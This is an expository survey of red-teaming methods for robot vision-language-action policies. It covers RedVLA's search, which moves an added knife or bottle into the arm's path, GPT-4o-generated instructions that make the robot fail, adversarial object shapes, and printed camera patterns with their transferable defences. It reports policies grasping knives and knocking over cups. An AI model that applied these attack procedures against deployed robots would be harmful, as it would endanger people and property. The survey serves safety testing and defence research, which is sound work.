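Red-teaming means deliberately searching for situations in which a system fails so that its developers can fix the problems. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy, and computer security experts later adopted the method. Researchers brought it to language models in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues had people try to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot, and Perez and colleagues had a second language model write the provocations. Red teams usually attack a finished model, unlike the grasping adversaries, which attacked a learner that was still training.

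A chatbot fails a red-teaming test by writing something harmful. *RedPhys* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) instead tests for mistaken judgements about physical scenes, such as whether a gripper has completed its task. A robot policy can also fail by breaking something.

### One added object

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simulated task that a policy can already do, such as putting a bowl on a plate. It keeps the instruction and adds a single object that the robot could damage or do damage with, such as a knife across the rim of the bowl or a wine bottle near the arm's path. The task is still possible, since the robot could steer around the bottle.

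Before each search, the researchers write a rule for what counts as a failure. Some rules require only one event, such as the robot gripping the knife. Others count events over the whole episode, such as repeated blows against the table. The rules that are hardest to trigger require two events in order, such as the robot turning on a stove and then putting a book on it.

The search has two stages:

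1. The policy does the task without the added object. A program records the hand's path and the places where the gripper closes, and puts the object where the hand travels, grasps or moves back and forth.
2. The policy tries again with the object in place. If the unsafe behaviour does not occur, the program finds the point where the hand came closest to the object, or the nearest place where the gripper closed if the aim is to make the robot grasp it. It shifts the object 1 cm towards that point, and the policy tries again, for up to ten rounds.

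A bottle 4 cm from the robot's path reaches it after four rounds if the robot keeps moving the same way. The program halves the step if the object would end up inside something else. The program only needs to observe how the robot moves, so the search also works on models whose inner workings are secret.

Zhang and colleagues tested six vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks. The table gives averages over ten groups of scenes, in percent.

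| Model | Unsafe behaviour occurred | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9 | 39.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5 | 44.7 |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9 | 48.4 |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6 | 45.3 |
| π0 | 93.2 | 54.6 |
| π0.5 | 95.5 | 62.1 |

The task-completion and unsafe-behavior rates for π0.5 add up to 157.6 percent, so it must have both completed the task and behaved unsafely in at least 57 percent of episodes. The success check ignores anything the arm knocks over on the way. Baxter's force sensor had a similar limitation in 2015.

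The more capable models behaved unsafely more often. Without an added object, OpenVLA completed 76.5 percent of its tasks, while its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1 percent. A robot that fails to reach a bowl, for example, can't pick up a knife lying on it. This probably also explains why OpenVLA completed the dangerous two-event sequences in only 23 to 28 percent of episodes, compared with 70 to 98 percent for the other models.

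### What the failure rates count

The rates in the table appear to count an episode as unsafe if the policy behaved unsafely in any round of the search. When Zhang and colleagues replayed the finished scenes, those tuned against π0.5 made it behave unsafely in 59.3 percent of single attempts, compared with 57.0 percent for the same scenes before tuning. Much of the gap between these rates and 95.5 percent may therefore come from giving the policy up to ten more chances to fail.

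Moving the object raised the single-attempt rate by about 10 points on average, even when the researchers had tuned the scenes against a different model. Steps of 1 mm, which hardly move the object in ten rounds, worked less well than steps of 1 cm. Starting from a random position gave worse results throughout, so the first stage of the search seems to account for much of its success.

On real Franka arms, π0 and π0.5 completed three simple tasks, such as putting a carrot on a bowl, in more than 90 percent of attempts. The researchers then placed a knife on the target object or cups along the arm's path. The robots grasped the knife or knocked over cups in more than 80 percent of attempts, with ten attempts per task. The failures therefore also occur outside the simulator, and a few everyday objects in fairly obvious places were enough to cause them.

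Zhang and colleagues used the simulated failures to train a separate guard rather than to retrain the policies. The guard reads π0's internal activity, estimates the risk at every step and stops the robot when the risk is too high, but the policy remains just as likely to attempt something unsafe. The guard reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 90.9 to 31.4 percent on familiar tasks and from 98.3 to 46.7 percent on two tasks left out of its training. Ordinary success dropped by about 4 points on the familiar tasks and 10 on the others.

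### Unusual wording and altered shapes

Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, changed only the robot's instructions. They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, a picture of the scene and a short description of the task, and asked it for instructions that would challenge the robot. The robot tried them in simulation, and the ones it failed became examples in the next request.

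One policy's success rate fell from 90 percent with the original instructions to 53 percent with the generated ones. On a second set of tasks, success fell from 79 to 3 percent. The policy tested there had trained on instructions written from templates, so almost any natural phrasing was new to it. OpenVLA's success at picking up a Coke can fell from 76.0 to 30.8 percent. The last two drops came from the first batch of generated instructions, before any feedback was used.

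Some of the attacks were unfair because a robot could follow the instruction exactly and still fail the test. For the task "push into drawer", for example, one generated instruction was "Start by identifying the drawer and open it fully." Karnik and colleagues suggest adding the instructions that policies failed on to the training data, but they did not retrain any policy. Unfair instructions would have to be removed first.

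In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for object shapes that make a policy fail. Their program shifts a few points on an object's surface, simulates the policy on many versions of the object, and further modifies the versions with the lowest success rates. In earlier work, Wang and colleagues had deformed objects around a fixed grasp, but here the robot could choose a new grasp for each shape.

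The search lowered a grasp-proposing network's success rate on 22 household objects by an average of 76.3 percent of its original value. Random changes at the same kind of points lowered it by 65.1 percent. The adversary's choices therefore mattered, but random changes alone produced most of the drop. On a real arm, with 20 attempts per shape, success fell from 80 to 30 percent for a mustard bottle and from 90 to 35 percent for a screwdriver.

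Goel and colleagues also repaired some failures, but only on a second task, inserting a plug into a socket. Two altered plugs had reduced success on a real arm from 90 percent to 22.5 and 55 percent. The researchers trained the policy further with reinforcement learning in simulation, in a separate run for each altered plug that also included the original. Success with the real altered plugs rose to 90 and 82.5 percent, in 40 attempts each, with no clear loss on the original. These were specialist policies, each built for one task.

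### The same loop, with a missing step

The table compares the grasping games of 2016 and 2019 with the three red-teaming methods.

| | Grasping games | RedVLA | Instructions | Object shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's goal | Get the object out of the gripper | Cause a specified kind of harm | Make the robot fail a task it trained on | Lower the success rate |
| Limits | A fixed set of shakes, snatches or pushes | One added object; the task stays possible | The wording should fit the task and scene | The shape must stay plausible |
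| What counts as failure | The object comes loose | The robot breaks a written safety rule | The robot does not complete the task | The robot does not complete the task |
| Does the adversary adapt? | Yes, while the learner trains | Yes, to a finished policy | Yes, to a finished policy, but some tests used only the first batch | Yes, to a finished policy |
| Do failures return to training? | Yes, throughout | Only to train a separate guard | No | Yes, for insertion only |

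The limits in every column serve much the same purpose. Duan and colleagues fixed the strength of each push so that a good grasp could withstand it. The limits on added objects, wording and shapes are meant to ensure that a better policy could succeed, so that a failure points to a weakness in the policy.

The clearest difference is in the last row. In the grasping games, a successful attack lowered the learner's reward or training target for that grasp, and the adversary then attacked the improved learner. Among the red-teaming methods, only the search for object shapes led researchers to retrain any policy, and they then tested each real plug policy on the altered shape it had trained on.

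### Which movement to correct

When an object came loose, Baxter's failure was simple to correct because the robot made only one choice per round, the point and angle of its grasp. The network also scored other grasps, so lowering the failed grasp's score made the robot more likely to choose a different one next time.

A generalist policy that chooses a movement ten times a second makes 400 choices in a 40-second task. Suppose the arm knocks over a bottle after 30 seconds. The mistake may have been the last movement, a wide turn three seconds earlier or an awkward grasp at the start. Marking the whole run as a failure would penalise hundreds of sound movements. It would also not show the right movement, which a policy that learns by imitation needs as an example. Reinforcement learning can work this out from a yes-or-no result, but only with many attempts. Goel and colleagues could use it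 because they worked in a simulator.

Liufu and colleagues measured the effect of adding failures to the training data. A policy trained on successful demonstrations folded a towel in 4 of 10 attempts. After further training on raw recordings of failures and recoveries, it never succeeded. With the mistakes cut from the recordings, it again succeeded in 4 of 10. The drop from four successes to none could be due to chance, which would produce a difference at least this large about 9 times in 100, but it fits their warning about imitating mistakes.

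Their solution was to label every moment with a value between 0 and 1. Successful runs and corrections get 1, and mistakes that lead to a correction get 0. For a run that simply fails, the value is

V × (1 − t/T)³

where V measures how closely the run resembles successful ones, t is the time elapsed and T is the length of the run. If V is 0.8, the value is 0.58 a tenth of the way through and 0.10 at the halfway point. The policy learns to associate movements with values, and in use it always receives the value 1. With four times as much recovery data, it folded the towel in 7 of 10 attempts with these labels and in 2 of 10 without them.

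The formula assumes that failed runs begin well and go wrong late. If the robot ruins the task with a bad grasp in the first few seconds, the formula gives that grasp a high value and any sensible movements afterwards low ones.

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) reuses failed runs without having to find the mistake. It cuts each run into short segments and labels them with what the robot actually did, for example that it moved the empty gripper to the left and opened it. These segments serve as correct examples of small movements. In 50 trials, a policy trained only on successful demonstrations lifted the gripper after closing it on nothing 82 percent of the time. Adding relabelled segments of failed and random movement reduced this to 44 percent. However, Liu and colleagues point out that relabelling can't create a correction that nobody recorded. If no recording shows the gripper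 reopening after an empty grasp, the policy has no example of it.

Knowing what the robot should have done isn't enough either. Kshitiz and colleagues let GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose AI model, control their robot directly on the LEGO task. It often planned the steps correctly but struggled with the movements. When the researchers' own policies practised a new task, only the successful runs were added to the training data, so the policies could not pick up bad habits from failures, but they also learned nothing from them.

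### Defences learned on other tasks

Attacks on the camera image avoid much of this difficulty because they don't change which movement is correct. This is true of both the altered pixels in Lechner and colleagues' experiments and a misleading printed pattern in front of the camera. Engineers can therefore train on attacked images without working out a new correction.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested whether such a defence also protects policies for other tasks. They trained policies to withstand the printed patterns, changing only the visual encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images. They then subtracted the encoder's old weights from its new ones and added the difference to the encoder of a policy that had been trained for another task, without attacked images.

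The lists of changes from the two tasks pointed in almost unrelated directions, so their average was much smaller than either list, just as the average of 10 steps north and 10 steps east is only about 7 steps long. To combine the lists, the researchers kept the direction of the average but scaled it up by a factor of about 1.35 to match the typical size of the originals.

They tested the method on a real arm with four tasks and 100 attempts per task in each condition.

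| Policy | Printed pattern | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 68.0% |
| Original | Yes | 20.3% |
| With changes from one other task | Yes | 27.5% |
| With combined changes from two other tasks | Yes | 45.8% |
| After defence training on the same task | Yes | 48.5% |

The combined changes recovered just over half of the lost performance. They did about as well as defence training on the task itself, and the 2.7-point gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers do not report how the defended policies did on the real arm without the pattern. In simulation, the defence usually reduced success only slightly, but π0's success on one group of long tasks fell from 81.0 to 75.8 percent.

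### An opponent the policy has not met

A defended policy may have learned to resist only the attacks it has seen. A fresh adversary, one that was absent from training and adapts to the policy during the test, can reveal this. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* includes a version of this test in simulation. For the first column of results, the researchers optimised the patterns against the undefended policy. For the second, they optimised new patterns against each defended policy, with the same amount of computation.

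| Tasks | Defence | Old patterns | New patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal tasks | None | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal tasks | Learned on other tasks | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Goal tasks | Learned on these tasks | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Long tasks | None | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Long tasks | Learned on other tasks | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| Long tasks | Learned on these tasks | 85.2% | 43.8% |

On the long tasks, the defence protected the policies only about half as well against new patterns as against old ones. The defended policies still did much better than undefended ones, so they had learned something general, but tests with the old patterns greatly overstated the strength of the defence. The real-arm trials do not appear to have included new patterns, so the 45.8 percent figure may also be too optimistic.

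The new patterns still came from the same attack method. One of the defences failed almost completely against a different method, with OpenVLA succeeding in 59.2 percent of episodes under the kind of attack its defence had covered and 2.0 percent under the other. A defence whose original training gave broader protection held up about equally well against both, at 72.4 and 71.8 percent. The learner in the hammer game had the same problem when it trained only against pulling and then faced an opponent that shook.

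The grasping games did not include a test against newly trained adversaries. Their final trials used plain lifts in 2016 and random pushes in 2019. RARL's policies did face such adversaries, but on tasks such as running and balancing.

Engineers could run the missing test on a grasping policy without much new equipment. They would freeze the policy, let a new adversary practise against it for a fixed number of attacks, and then count how many objects the adversary dislodged in further trials. Random attacks with the same force limits would serve as a baseline. Running the same test on a policy trained without an adversary would show whether adversarial training had helped.

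### Resemblance without a record of influence

The grasping games resemble red-teaming. Baxter's adversary looked for the attack most likely to succeed and used shakes about as strong as an ordinary arm movement might produce. Its results became labels for the next round of training, so the games went further than RedVLA or the search for difficult instructions, which left the policies unchanged. The games foreshadow red-teaming if "foreshadow" only means that an earlier method had the main features of a later one.

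The citations do not show that red-teaming of generalist policies developed from adversarial training. The reference lists of *RedVLA*, the instruction study, the shape study and the study of transferable defences do not include the 2016 or 2019 grasping papers, RARL or GraspARL. Goel and colleagues credit computer security with the idea. Karnik and colleagues cite Perez's work on language models, and *RedVLA* cites Perez, Ganguli and Karnik, so the documented link is from chatbots to robots.

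Work can also influence later papers that don't cite it. Pinto and Gupta worked at Carnegie Mellon University when they trained Baxter, and Zackory Erickson, of the same university, co-wrote both the shape study and Kshitiz and colleagues' paper on disturbed demonstrations. This is very weak evidence of influence, because many roboticists have worked there. Both groups could easily have developed similar methods independently, since training on a system's own mistakes was already common in computer vision.

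The attacks also have different targets. *RedVLA* compares 13 methods for attacking robot policies. Ten change the instruction's wording, the image's pixels or both, and the other three alter sensor readings, lighting or objects. None pulls on what the robot is holding. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) notes that visual attacks change what the policy observes but not how the robot's body carries out a command. A policy could pass all of these tests and still hold a rod by its end, because only a force on the object reveals that the grip is weak.

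### When a person interferes with the robot

No 2026 study appears to have had a person or a second robot repeatedly attack a generalist policy's grasp and then trained the policy on the failed grasps. In *Adversarial Data Collection*, a person disturbed a human operator's work instead of a policy's. In the closest match, by Liufu and colleagues, a person moved the object, obstructed the arms or forced the object to slip while a policy based on π0.5 was running.

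They also trained on physical failures. People set up difficult situations by hand, such as a misplaced object, and a teleoperator then brought the task back on course. In simulation, a program introduced errors, such as a slipping grasp, while a planner carried out the task, and the planner demonstrated the recovery. The training data also included failures that policies had produced on their own.

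Success under disturbance rose from 20 to 75 percent, measured over 20 attempts per policy at pouring water and folding a towel. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and the people running the trials did not know which policy they were testing. With a quarter of the recovery data, the same method succeeded in only 6 of 20 attempts.

The interference was milder than in the grasping games. The person disturbed each trial once, at a stage fixed in advance, and did not search for the moment when the policy was most vulnerable. The training also taught the robot to recover after losing an object, which is useful for a towel but not for a glass, which can break when dropped.
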